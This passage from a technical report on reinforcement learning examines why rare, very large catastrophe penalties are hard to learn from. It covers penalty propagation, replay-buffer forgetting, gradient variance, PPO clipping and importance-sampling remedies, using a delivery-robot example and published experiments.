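The best policy was the same in all three cases, yet A2C learned it in only one. The failure at 0.001 suggests that dividing all of the robot's rewards by 10,000 could also stop an agent from learning.

The paper doesn't isolate the cause. One possible cause is the 0.5 limit on the gradient's norm, which would make the critic slow to reach predictions in the hundreds. Adding PopArt brought the score at 1,000 back to 0.996, which fits the view that the critic's large targets were the problem. The effect also depends on the task. In simplified versions of two Atari games, A2C agents trained with rewards 100 times larger kept 92% of their normal performance in Breakout and 70% in Freeway.

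Multiplying all rewards by a constant makes every target larger but preserves the ratios between them, so a designer can undo it by dividing by the same constant. A rare catastrophe penalty leaves the ordinary targets near 1 and adds an occasional −10,000, and no single scaling constant suits both. The Catch result is therefore evidence that a standard agent can fail when its targets are large, but it doesn't measure the harm a rare penalty would do.

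Other results suggest that optimisers handle the two cases differently. Schaul and colleagues found that Adam made updates of roughly the same size from large losses in different Atari games. Rescaling the errors in addition to using Adam made little difference to an agent with one value function. But in van Hasselt and colleagues' regression task with the rare huge target, RMSProp, an optimiser that divides by a running average similar to Adam's, did about as well as plain SGD.

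The Atari game Asterix contains a rare catastrophe penalty by accident. Its six-digit score counter resets to zero at one million, so an agent that plays well enough to get there receives a reward of −1,000,000 in a single step. Schaul and colleagues call such an event "disruptive to any agent" and note that the ideal policy is to stop scoring just before the counter resets.

### Lasting damage to the network

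A large update may also leave the network less able to learn afterwards, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Many networks consist of units that output zero when their total input is negative. With a top weight of 1, the SGD update for the robot's collision lowers the constant term of such a unit by 10. If the unit's input normally lies between −3 and 3, it now outputs zero in every state. Its own weights then receive no gradient, so ordinary training can't reactivate it. Adam would lower the same term by only about 0.032, so a single spike would be much less likely to cause this kind of damage.

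Large targets alone don't necessarily cause such damage. In a simulated maze task, Kim and colleagues found that raising the reward scale increased the share of the critic's units that were active, up to about half, and improved the agent's results. These gains again required layer normalisation, and the experiment scaled every reward together rather than enlarging one penalty.

Adam's settings may matter too. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) describes studies that link the collapse of trained policies to the mismatch between Adam's fast average of gradients and its slow average of squared gradients. It reports that bringing the two decay rates closer can prevent some of these failures. If both rates were 0.9, ordinary updates would regain half their size about 140 steps after a spike of 10,000, instead of 10,400. The collision would then move a weight by only about 6 learning rates in total,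 instead of 32. But the benefit isn't consistent across tasks. Ellis and colleagues found no significant difference from the default settings when they tried equal rates for a PPO agent in Craftax, a survival game.

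## How does the penalty spread to earlier states, and why does it fade again?

With bootstrapping, the penalty for a collision reaches the junction, where the delivery robot chooses its route, only through the predictions for the states in between. This can take a long time, and the penalty's effect at the junction can fade once the robot has learned to avoid collisions.

### One state per trip

The target for a collision on the last delivery is −9,999. It contains no prediction for a next state, so it is exact even if the critic is badly wrong everywhere else. Every earlier target depends on the critic's predictions.

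Suppose the robot keeps a table of values, has a learning rate of 0.1 and has so far made only ordinary short trips. Its predictions run from 1 with one delivery left to 12 at the junction. Then it has a collision on the last delivery. The table shows when the penalty first affects each state:

| Trip | Deliveries left | Old value | Target | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 1 | −9,999 | −999 |
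| Next trip | 2 | 2 | 1 − 999 = −998 | −98 |
| Two trips later | 3 | 3 | 1 − 98 = −97 | −7 |
| Three trips later | 4 | 4 | 1 − 7 = −6 | 3 |

The penalty moves back one state per trip, and its initial effect shrinks tenfold each time, but larger effects follow on later trips. The value of the short route at the junction falls below 10 only on the 44th short trip after the collision. A robot that always picks the higher value then switches to the safe route and stops collecting data on the short one, so the estimate stays at about 9.6. That corresponds to an effective severity of about 2,400, just above the break-even penalty.

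Wang and Ueda (2021), in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, point out that Q-learning's learning time grows in proportion to the length of such a chain. The learning time of the residual gradient method, which adjusts the prediction for the next state as well as the current one, grows with the square of the length. When Wang and Ueda doubled the width of a small grid task, Q-learning took about four times as long and the residual gradient method about eight times as long. A factor of two in each slowdown came from having twice as many squares to sample.

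Discounting also makes the penalty smaller in earlier states. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 10,000 that is 100 steps ahead counts for about 3,700, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 37%. At 1,000 steps it counts for 0.43, less than the reward for one delivery.

### Waiting for the target network

The penalty spreads much more slowly with a target network. The critic can learn the value of the last state before a collision immediately, because the target for that state needs no prediction. The target for the state before it uses a prediction from an older copy of the critic, which doesn't reflect the collision until the next refresh. The penalty then takes one more refresh to reach each earlier state.

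One agent in Saunders and colleagues' study refreshed its target network every 10,000 steps. At that rate, the penalty takes 19 refreshes, or about 190,000 steps, to reach a state twenty moves before a catastrophe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) used an interval of 2,500 steps, which would reduce the delay to about 47,500 steps.

The delivery robot's junction is twelve moves before the collision, so the penalty takes 11 refreshes, or 110,000 steps, to reach it. If the robot always takes the short route, it makes about 9,200 trips in that time and has about nine more collisions. The delay is shorter in programs that blend the critic into the target network at each step. If the old weights make up 99.9% of the blend, the target network lags by about 1,000 updates, so eleven links add about 11,000 updates.

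These figures leave out spill-over between similar states, which can change the prediction for an earlier state sooner, whether or not one state leads to the other.

Multi-step returns shorten the wait. They add up n actual rewards before using a prediction:

y = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ·V(sₙ)

With n = 10, the penalty appears directly in the targets of the ten states before the collision, and a single refresh carries it back another ten:

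| Rewards per target (n) | Refreshes needed, twenty moves back | Wait at 10,000 steps per refresh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 190,000 |
| 3 | 6 | 60,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 10,000 |

However, these targets are noisier, and they depend on the actions the agent actually took. If a random final move caused the collision, all ten earlier states receive the penalty, even if a better move would have avoided it.

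### Cliff walking

Whether such mistakes should count against earlier states depends on the policy the critic is meant to evaluate. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with cliff walking, the grid task with a reward of −1 per step and −100 for stepping off the edge. The agent has to get from one end of the cliff to the other, and a fall sends it back to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted value, except on 10% of steps, when it picks one of the four directions at random.

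Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning with Sarsa, which uses the action that the agent actually takes next, a′, instead of the best one:

y = r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning learns the path along the edge and sometimes falls off because of its random moves. Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid and earns more reward during training.

The difference comes from the maximum in Q-learning's target. On a square at the edge, stepping down has a value near −100, but moving right is safe, so the maximum excludes the value of stepping down. The penalty therefore spreads back no further than the last state with a safe action. Raising it from 100 to 10,000 would change the value of stepping down but not the values of earlier states.

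Sarsa's targets average over the agent's random moves. The chance of a random step down is 0.1/4, or 0.025, so with C = 10,000 each step along the edge costs 250 on average. One row higher, a fall takes two slips in a row. If the agent climbs straight back after a slip, the costs are roughly:

| Row | Slips needed for a fall | Cost per step, C = 100 | Cost per step, C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
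| Edge | 1 | 2.5 | 250 |
| One row up | 2 | 0.06 | 6.25 |
| Two rows up | 3 | 0.002 | 0.16 |

Moving up one row adds only two steps to the path. With the larger penalty, even the second row is too risky, because ten steps there lower the expected return by about 62.

Q-learning's values suit an agent that will stop exploring after training, while Sarsa's suit one that will keep making random moves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the two methods eventually reach the same values if exploration fades to zero in the right way. But Q-learning's values leave out the harm from falls during training, which matters when an agent learns in the real world.

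Q-learning's values exclude only the effects of the agent's own random actions. Chance events in the environment, such as a gust of wind at the edge or the delivery robot's collisions, still lower them. Once the robot is on the short route, no action avoids the risk, so taking the maximum over actions does not remove the penalty, which spreads back along the route as far as the junction. At the junction the robot can choose the safe route, so the junction's value is 10 whether C is 10,000 or a million.

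In tasks with continuous actions, such as steering angles, the program usually can't search every action for the maximum, so it uses the actor's current choice. *The Problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) studied a task in which one small move to the left earns a reward and ends the episode. In about 1% of runs, the actor had settled on always moving right. The agent still found the reward now and then through random moves, but its value never spread to earlier states, because the targets were calculated as if the agent would move right. Supplying perfect examples after 20,000 steps did not fix these runs. The same rule would stop a penalty from spreading to earlier states whenever the actor's current action is safe, and would let it spread whenever that action is dangerous, even if a safe one exists.

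### Errors that feed on themselves

Bootstrapping passes on errors as well as penalties. A standard example, which van Hasselt and colleagues use, has two states and a single weight w. The critic predicts w for one state and 2w for the state that follows it. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. If training updates only the earlier state, the change in w is proportional to

γ·2w − w = (2γ − 1)·w

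For any γ above 0.5, this update pushes w further from zero. With γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update, so an initial error of 1 becomes about 11,500 after 100 updates. Each update raises the prediction for the earlier state, but it raises the target by nearly twice as much because both states share the weight.

If the agent learned from its own current behaviour, it would also update the later state regularly, and those updates would pull w back towards zero. The combination of bootstrapping, shared weights and data from another policy is called the deadly triad. In general, according to Wang and Ueda, the error on a single transition grows if an update changes the discounted prediction for the next state more than it changes the prediction for the current one. Neighbouring states often look alike, so realistic tasks can come close to meeting this condition.

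In this example, the growth rate of the errors depends only on γ, the learning rate and the way the states share the weight, so a catastrophe penalty doesn't affect whether the values diverge. If they do diverge, the penalty makes the errors enormous sooner, because an error that starts at 10,000 is already as large as an error of 1 would be after 99 updates.

A target network slows the growth. While the target network is frozen, w can rise only to 1.98 times its old value, and it can't grow further until the next refresh. Growing by a factor of 11,500 then takes 14 refreshes instead of 100 updates, but w still diverges. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) prove in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* that training converges for linear critics with ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights, and in some cases a limit on how far the target network can move. Ridge regularisation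 biases the values towards zero, which could understate a severe catastrophe.

We only partly know how often this happens in deep Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN variants on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no correct value could exceed 100 in absolute value. They called anything larger soft divergence. Values never grew without limit, but they often exceeded a million before returning to a plausible range. Runs with unrealistic values tended to perform worse.

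Plain Q-learning, with no target network, showed soft divergence in 61% of runs. Variants that took their predictions from a target network were the most stable. Other settings mattered too:

| Change | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, from 1 to 10 rewards per target | 94% → 21% |
| Q-learning, from small to larger networks | 53% → 67% |
| Q-learning, from uniform to strongly prioritised replay | 52% → 77% |
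| Double Q-learning, from uniform to strongly prioritised replay | 2% → 23% |

Double Q-learning chooses the next action with one network and evaluates it with another, which reduces the overestimation caused by taking the maximum. Prioritised replay draws transitions with large errors more often, which may help the agent learn more from a rare collision. In its simplest form, a collision with an error of 10,000 is as likely to enter a batch as 10,000 ordinary transitions with an error of 1 combined. The last two rows suggest that replaying one collision so often is also risky.

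Because the rewards were clipped, the study provides little evidence about how a real catastrophe penalty would affect these rates. Such a penalty would also make divergence harder to notice. A prediction of −5,000 is clearly wrong when no correct value exceeds 100 in magnitude, but it might be correct when C = 10,000.

Wang and Ueda found settings in which DQN did diverge. In Space Invaders, they discarded a random half of the agent's transitions and replaced the usual Huber loss with the squared error, which doesn't dampen large errors. With transitions missing, the critic often had to learn from predictions for next states that it had no data to correct. Their algorithm, C-DQN, learned stably from the same data. For each transition, it estimates the next state's value with both the target network and the current network, computes the squared error for each estimate, and trains on the larger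 error. For a terminal catastrophe, the two errors are identical, so the penalty keeps its full size. Wang and Ueda note that C-DQN can settle on slightly wrong values when outcomes are random, as they are for the delivery robot.

More recent methods limit the critic itself. In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with large critics, which tend to amplify bootstrapped errors. They rescale each weight vector in the network to length 1 after every update, normalise the signals inside the network, and make only two updates for every 1,024 new transitions. When they added these components one at a time, weights and gradients stopped growing uncontrollably and the robots performed better. FlashSAC outperformed the earlier methods on over 60 tasks, most clearly on complicated robots such as humanoids and dexterous hands.

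None of these components is designed for rare extreme rewards, and one could cause problems when they occur. FlashSAC's critic predicts returns within a fixed range, and the program divides all rewards by a factor that keeps returns within that range. If the range were −10 to 10, one return of about −10,000 would shrink the reward for each delivery to about 0.001.

### How collisions leave the data

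Once the critic has learned the penalty correctly and the robot takes the safe route, the robot almost never collides. The replay buffer then receives few new examples of collisions while the old ones drop out.

A common buffer size is one million transitions, which is about 100,000 safe trips at ten steps each. If the robot picks a route at random on a small share of trips, half of those random choices are the short route, and one short trip in 1,000 ends in a collision:

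| Trips with a random choice | Short trips in the buffer | Average number of collisions in the buffer | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 500 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 95% |

With 1% exploration, the buffer usually contains hundreds of short trips and no collision. These data are evidence that the short route is worth 12, so a critic trained on them will move towards that value. The robot then returns to the short route and has a collision after about 1,000 trips on average, after which the penalty has to spread back to the junction again.

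The same thing can happen without a neural network. In the table-based example, the robot stopped taking the short route when the route's estimated value was 9.6. If it never took that route again, the estimate would never change. But if it occasionally explored the route, the first trips would carry more of the penalty back to the junction, lowering the estimate to about −114, and later trips would gradually raise it. After about 184 such trips without another collision, the estimate would again be above 10.

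A neural network can also lose the penalty without any new visits to the short route, because states share weights and updates for other states change them. The replay buffer protects against this only while it still holds the relevant examples. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained on four simulated parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. SAC, a method with a buffer of one million transitions, could still do the first task until about step one million, then forgot it as new data replaced the old. PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates, showed signs of forgetting soon after the task changed. These agents forgot skills rather than penalties, but examples of a penalty disappear from the buffer in the same way.

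A larger buffer delays the loss. Partly for this reason, Kim and colleagues gave FlashSAC a buffer of ten million transitions, which would raise the average number of stored collisions in the 1% case from 0.5 to 5. They found that performance improved up to this size, but a buffer of 50 million slowed learning because the agent sampled recent data less often.

Another option is to replace stored transitions at random instead of deleting the oldest first, which lets some old ones survive much longer. When Wang and Ueda tried this, DQN diverged in Space Invaders, probably because the buffer may keep a transition but delete the one that followed it. With a buffer a tenth of the size, DQN neither diverged nor benefited, whereas C-DQN benefited. Keeping old collisions can therefore make training less stable unless the program also keeps the steps around them or uses a more robust loss.

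### A model that remembers danger

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) studied this kind of forgetting in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They argue that a large negative reward doesn't solve the problem for a typical DQN, because the agent stops avoiding the catastrophe once examples of it have left the replay buffer.

The game Adventure Seeker was designed to show how an agent can learn to avoid a catastrophe and then lose that ability with further training. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 per step, plus some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so the player gets more reward higher on the hill, but it falls and dies if it goes past either end. A good policy needs only one threshold, moving right below it and left above it. DQN quickly learned to avoid falling,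 but with further training it collapsed into always moving right and fell again. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, DQN settled into a constant rate of failures, although a perfect policy would never drop the pole.

In both games, as Lipton and colleagues describe them, when a catastrophe happens DQN loses only the rewards it would have earned by continuing. The experiments are good evidence that agents forget catastrophes they have learned to avoid, but they don't test whether agents would remember a penalty of 10,000 for longer.

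Their remedy, intrinsic fear, is a second network that estimates the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the program stores the states just before it in a danger buffer, while states further from any catastrophe go into a safe buffer. It trains the fear model on batches drawn half from each, so dangerous states never become rare in its training data. The Q-learning target then becomes

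y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ·F(s′)

where the fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. (The paper leaves out the discount factor here.) The penalty now starts several steps before the catastrophe and applies every time the agent enters a dangerous state, so it no longer depends on a recent accident.

In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed a radius of 20. With a smaller radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole up. In the better runs, it often gave probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, and the researchers suspect that this gradual warning was easier to learn from.

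They also tested three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe and using a fear factor of only 0.5. Agents with a fear model earned more reward in all three games and had fewer catastrophes in Asteroids. In Seaquest their catastrophe rate was about the same as DQN's, possibly because the agents had learned that it was worthwhile to trade lives for points.

Lipton and colleagues report that training with a large fear factor λ was more stable when they raised λ gradually from zero, reaching its full value after 1,000 steps in Adventure Seeker. This is direct, though informal, evidence that suddenly introducing a large penalty can disturb training. They also tried sampling catastrophes from memory more often without a fear model, but this did no better than plain DQN, possibly because a catastrophic transition by itself corrects only the value of the last state before the catastrophe,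 when it may be too late for the agent to change course.

The paper proves that intrinsic fear lowers the average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters dangerous states. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy is in danger on at most a fraction ε of steps, then the average reward per step falls by at most λε. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, it falls by at most 0.04.

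Balanced batches can make the fear model overestimate danger when collisions are a matter of chance. If a state makes up the same share of the danger buffer as of the safe buffer, the model learns a probability of 0.5 for it, even if only one visit in 1,000 led to a collision. With a fear factor of λ = 10,000, the target would then drop by 5,000 on every ordinary trip, although the true expected loss is 10. A fear factor of 20 would give the right deduction, so the factor can't simply be set to the intended severity.

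Other researchers have since used the same kind of memory. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) keeps separate buffers of safe and unsafe transitions so that its safety predictor continues to train on failures after they become rare. The predictor mainly filters out dangerous actions, so the method doesn't have to pass a large penalty through the ordinary critic.

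### Forgetting in Pong and Road Runner

Saunders and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that agents also forget large explicit penalties. In their version of Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen counted as a catastrophe. The agent used A3C, an actor-critic method with no replay buffer, so it discarded each example almost immediately.

To find out why catastrophes continued, the researchers examined an agent that had already mastered the game. A separate program blocked its catastrophic actions and gave it a penalty for each attempt, which let them count attempts safely. They compared normal training with a learning rate of zero, and the usual random choice of actions with always taking the most probable one:

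| Learning | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| On | Random, by probability | 0.012 (0.004) |
| On | Most probable | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Off | Random, by probability | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Off | Most probable | 0 (0) |

Turning learning off reduced the number of attempts, both when actions were chosen randomly and when the most probable action was always taken. The drop from 0.012 to 0.003 is only about twice its standard error, but the drop from 0.079 to 0 is much clearer. With learning on, always taking the most probable action increased the number of attempts. It would have reduced them if random choices had been the main cause.

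The agent's policy shows the same instability. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. At 0.3, the agent would soon try the action again. Stopping training prevents these swings, but it only helps if training stops while the probability is low.

Saunders and colleagues didn't vary the size of the penalty. A larger penalty would have a stronger effect each time the agent received it, but the agent still wouldn't receive it while avoiding the catastrophe.

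In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. The agent that received penalties without any blocking sometimes got stuck in a policy that made it die quickly and collect large negative rewards. This happened at random times during training. The experiments did not isolate the cause, which could have been forgetting, the disruptive effect of the huge penalties, or both.

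## How much noise does a rare penalty add to returns and policy gradients?

Even an agent that never forgot a collision would have few to learn from, so its estimates would depend heavily on how many happened to occur. The resulting noise affects both the critic's values and the policy gradient.

### The variance of the return

On the short route, the penalty X equals −C with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average of X is −pC and the average of X² is pC², so the variance is

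Var(X) = pC² − (pC)² = p(1 − p)C²

With p = 0.001 and C = 10,000, the variance is 99,900 and the standard deviation is about 316, although the route's expected return is only 2. The twelve deliveries add no variance because they are the same on every trip.

Averaging over N trips divides the standard deviation by √N, so estimating the short route's value with a standard error of 1 takes about 100,000 trips. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that estimating an event's probability μ with a relative error of ε takes (1 − μ)/(με²) samples. An error of 1 is 10% of the robot's expected loss of 10, so the rule gives the same number of trips. For a failure with a probability of one in a billion, the same relative error takes about 10¹¹ samples.

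The robot needs less precision than this to pick the right route, because the two routes differ by 8. Even so, the result after 1,000 trips is mostly luck:

| Collisions in 1,000 short trips | Probability | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 12 |
| 1 | 37% | 2 |
| 2 | 18% | −8 |
| 3 | 6% | −18 |
| 4 or more | 2% | −28 or lower |

In the first case, the short route looks better than the safe one. It takes about 4,600 trips to bring the probability of that mistake below 1%.

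A larger penalty widens the gap between the routes, but it adds noise in nearly the same proportion. The standard error equals the gap after 1,561 trips if the penalty C is 10,000, and after 1,040 trips if C is 100,000. No penalty can reduce the number of trips below 999, because the robot learns about collisions only by experiencing them.

Designers often raise the penalty when the disaster is less likely, so that the expected loss stays the same. This makes the noise worse:

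| Collision probability | Penalty for an expected loss of 10 | Standard deviation | Trips for a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 99 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 316 | 99,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,162 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 100,000,000 | 31,623 | 1 billion |

A critic with a constant learning rate η never averages the noise away completely, because each new target moves its prediction by the same fraction of the error. If the targets have a standard deviation of 316, the prediction fluctuates with a standard deviation of 316·√(η/(2 − η)). This is 73 for η = 0.1. For η = 0.001 it is 7, which is still almost as large as the gap between the routes. A learning rate of about 0.00002 would reduce it to 1.

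### Noise in the policy gradient

A policy-gradient method estimates its update from N trips as

g = (1/N) · Σ (G − b)·∇log π(a|s)

where G is the return of a trip and b is a baseline, usually the critic's V(s). Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability q of choosing the short route, with q = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient of log π is then 1 − q for the short route and −q for the safe one. With q = 0.5 and b = 6, there are three kinds of trip:

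| Trip | Probability | Return minus baseline | Contribution to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | +4 | −2 |
| Short, no collision | 0.4995 | +6 | +3 |
| Short, collision | 0.0005 | −9,994 | −4,997 |

The average contribution is −2, which correctly makes the short route less likely, but the standard deviation is about 112, or 56 times the size of the average. Collisions account for almost all of the variance, which is close to q(1 − q)²·pC². The variance therefore grows with pC², while the useful signal grows only with pC.

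With 100 trips per batch, 95% of batches contain no collision. The average gradient in those batches is about +0.5, which makes the short route more likely. The other 5% have a gradient of about −50. The gradient is correct on average, but most updates go in the wrong direction.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) includes a proof about rewards that are zero unless some event happens. In any direction, the ratio of the average gradient to its root-mean-square size is at most the square root of the event's probability. The paper is about rare successes, but the proof applies equally to rare failures. The probability of a collision on a trip is 0.0005, so the ratio for the collision part of the gradient is at most 0.022, regardless of the size of the penalty, which cancels out.

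The problem gets worse as the robot improves. The standard error of the gradient falls to the size of its average after about 3,100 trips when the robot takes the short route half the time, but only after about 156,000 trips when it does so 1% of the time.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe the same difficulty for self-driving cars, which encounter fewer dangerous events to learn from as they become safer. They compare ordinary gradient estimates with estimates that set the contribution of all non-critical data to zero. For events with probability p = 10⁻ʳ, they prove that the ordinary estimate has at least 10ʳ times the variance of the other. They call this exponential growth in the rarity r, which is the same as growth in proportion to 1/p.

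The proof assumes that non-critical data contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that critical and non-critical data have the same average squared gradient. The second assumption is far from true when the penalty is huge. One collision contributes over 1,600 times as much as an ordinary short trip, so nearly all the noise comes from collisions. Ignoring the ordinary trips would reduce the variance of the robot's gradient by less than 0.1%.

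### Why a baseline can't remove it

A baseline removes differences in return that are predictable from the state. If some days had twice as many parcels, for example, subtracting V(s) would stop the robot from crediting its choice of route for the higher return on a busy day.

The robot leaves the junction before chance determines whether it collides, so any baseline calculated at the junction is the same for trips with and without a collision. Using the exact value of 6 as the baseline reduces the variance of the robot's gradient only from about 12,497 to about 12,488.

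An actor-critic method can avoid this noise by replacing the return G with the critic's prediction Q(s, a). If the critic is accurate, every short trip has an advantage of −4, with or without a collision. But the critic has to learn that value from the same few collisions, so the noise appears in the critic's estimates instead.

### What PPO limits

PPO, the policy-gradient method mentioned in earlier sections, makes several updates with each batch of data. It tracks how far the policy has moved since it collected the data by the ratio ρ = π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s), and it maximises the average of

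min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip limits ρ to the given range and ε is often 0.2. For an action with a negative advantage, the gradient becomes zero once the action's probability has fallen by more than 20%. If the action has become more likely instead, the full advantage still applies.

Ratio clipping does not limit the advantage. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* that clipping has no effect on the first update with a new batch, because ρ is then 1. So the robot's collision enters that update with its full advantage of −9,994.

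On later updates, clipping limits how much a collision can change the policy, however large the penalty. Suppose the advantages come from actual returns, and PPO makes many small updates with each batch until clipping stops the policy from changing further. A batch with a collision then lowers the short route's probability from 0.5 to about 0.4, while a batch without one raises it to about 0.6. With 100 trips per batch, 19 batches in 20 contain no collision, so the robot learns to take the short route.

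Garg and colleagues measured how heavy-tailed PPO's gradients were, or how often they took extreme values, on eight simulated robot tasks. On the first update with each batch, outliers in the advantages were the only source of heavy tails. These outliers were mostly negative and became more extreme during training. Clipping negative advantages, with a threshold tuned for each task, improved the agents' performance on five of the eight tasks.

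This is good evidence that extreme negative advantages can make training harder. But the researchers attribute these outliers mainly to a critic that overestimated the value of bad actions, so removing them did little harm. A collision penalty is different because the designer intended it to be an outlier.

The same conflict affects their proposed replacement for PPO's clipping. It splits each batch into blocks, averages the gradient within each block, and combines the averages with a geometric median, a kind of middle point that a few extreme blocks can't move far. This nearly matched standard PPO's performance on seven of the eight tasks. The robot has only one parameter, so the geometric median is the ordinary median, and it points the wrong way unless about half the blocks contain a collision, which takes about 1,400 trips per block.

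Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, goes further and deliberately mutes rare failures. The method multiplies each term of the policy gradient by

1/(1 + e^−(A·ℓ))

where ℓ = −log π(a|s) is large for actions that the policy rarely takes. The factor is close to 1 for a rare action that turned out well and close to 0 for a rare action that turned out badly. Osband argues that the policy already avoids the second kind of action, so pushing its probability down further achieves little. On 28 simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat the best of the methods it was compared with in most cases.

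*Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) proves that the factor must depend on the sign of the advantage. A factor based only on the action's probability could not suppress rare failures without also suppressing rare successes.

The method measures how unusual the action was but not how unusual the outcome was. This is a problem when an ordinary action leads to a rare disaster. If the robot takes the short route half the time, ℓ is only 0.69, but a collision still gives A·ℓ = −6,927 and a factor of practically zero. The average gradient changes from −2 to about +0.53, so the robot learns to prefer the short route. The problem disappears if the advantages come from an accurate critic, because the short route's advantage is then −4 on every trip.

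### Making collisions common in a simulator

Instead of muting collisions, a program can generate more of them and give each one less weight. This technique is importance sampling. If a simulator produces collisions with probability p̂ instead of p, the program multiplies the return of each collision trip by p/p̂ and the return of each ordinary trip by (1 − p)/(1 − p̂). The average stays correct, but the noise can be much lower:

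| Collision rate in the simulator | Weight of a collision | Standard deviation | Trips for a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (natural rate) | 1 | 316 | 99,900 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 101 | 10,100 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 34 | 1,150 |
| 45% | 0.0022 | 22 | 480 |
| 90% | 0.0011 | 39 | 1,540 |

At 90%, the ordinary trips are now rare. Each has a weight of about 10, and they cause most of the noise.

Frank and colleagues applied this idea to temporal-difference learning. In their model, each step has a small probability ε of a rare event, which then determines the next state. Otherwise, the next state depends on the current state and the agent's action as usual. Besides being infrequent, a rare event must lead to states that are unreachable in normal operation and that have a large effect on the value function.

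The best simulated rate depends on how much each kind of transition contributes to the value:

ε* = |T|/(|T| + |U|)

T is the event's probability times the average target after it, and U is the same product for normal transitions. For the robot's short route, T is 0.001 × (−9,988), or about −10, and U is 0.999 × 12, or about 12. These values give the 45% in the table.

Their algorithm, REASA, estimates T and U with running averages, so neither has to be known in advance. It starts with a simulated event rate of 50% and adjusts the rate as these averages change, keeping it away from 0 and 1 so that it continues to sample both kinds of transition. At each step, it multiplies the temporal-difference target by the appropriate weight. Frank and colleagues prove that the value estimates converge to the correct values when they are stored in a table, and to the same estimates as ordinary temporal-difference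 learning when the critic is linear.

They first tested REASA on small random processes with ten normal states and one rare-event state. The event had a probability of 0.001 and an average reward of 10,000, while normal rewards averaged about 1. The delivery robot example has the same proportions, but its rare event brings a penalty instead of a reward. They gave ordinary temporal-difference learning 2,300 real steps for each step of REASA, enough for a 90% chance of seeing the event. REASA was still more accurate on average over 70 runs. It also did nearly as well as an earlier algorithm that can change every transition probability in the simulator.

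The second test was a telecommunications network linking ten cities. Each link failed about once every four years, and undelivered traffic carried a very large penalty, so rewards ranged from −10 million to 100,000. Because of this range, the researchers started with a learning rate of only 2⁻¹⁵, or about 0.00003. REASA made each link fail about once every 54 days and quickly reached a stable estimate of the network's value. Ordinary temporal-difference learning reached the same estimate more slowly and with much more noise.

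Both tests evaluated a fixed policy, so they don't show whether REASA helps an agent find a better one. The method also requires a simulator with an adjustable event rate, and the designer must know the true rate. If the robot collided once in 1,000 trips but the designer believed it was once in 10,000, the weights would be ten times too small. The estimate would converge to 11 instead of 2, and the short route would look better.

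Simulators of this kind exist for some commercial systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two learned sampling methods to a self-driving truck system and found rare failures that ordinary random testing had missed. The methods were used to test the system, not to train it.

### Learning what to oversample

A designer may not know which conditions lead to a disaster. Ciosek and Whiteson (2016), in *Off-Environment RL with Rare Events*, address this with a method called OFFER. It assumes that the simulator can control conditions such as wind speed or friction, which are random in the real world. Training alternates between two steps:

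1. The program runs a trip under its current distribution of conditions and updates the policy with an importance-weighted policy gradient.
2. It then adjusts the distribution of conditions to reduce the variance of that gradient.

Conditions that lead to crashes have a large effect on the gradient, so the second step tends to make them more common. For the first step, Ciosek and Whiteson use a separate learning rate for each parameter, because the best rate depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between rare disasters and ordinary events.

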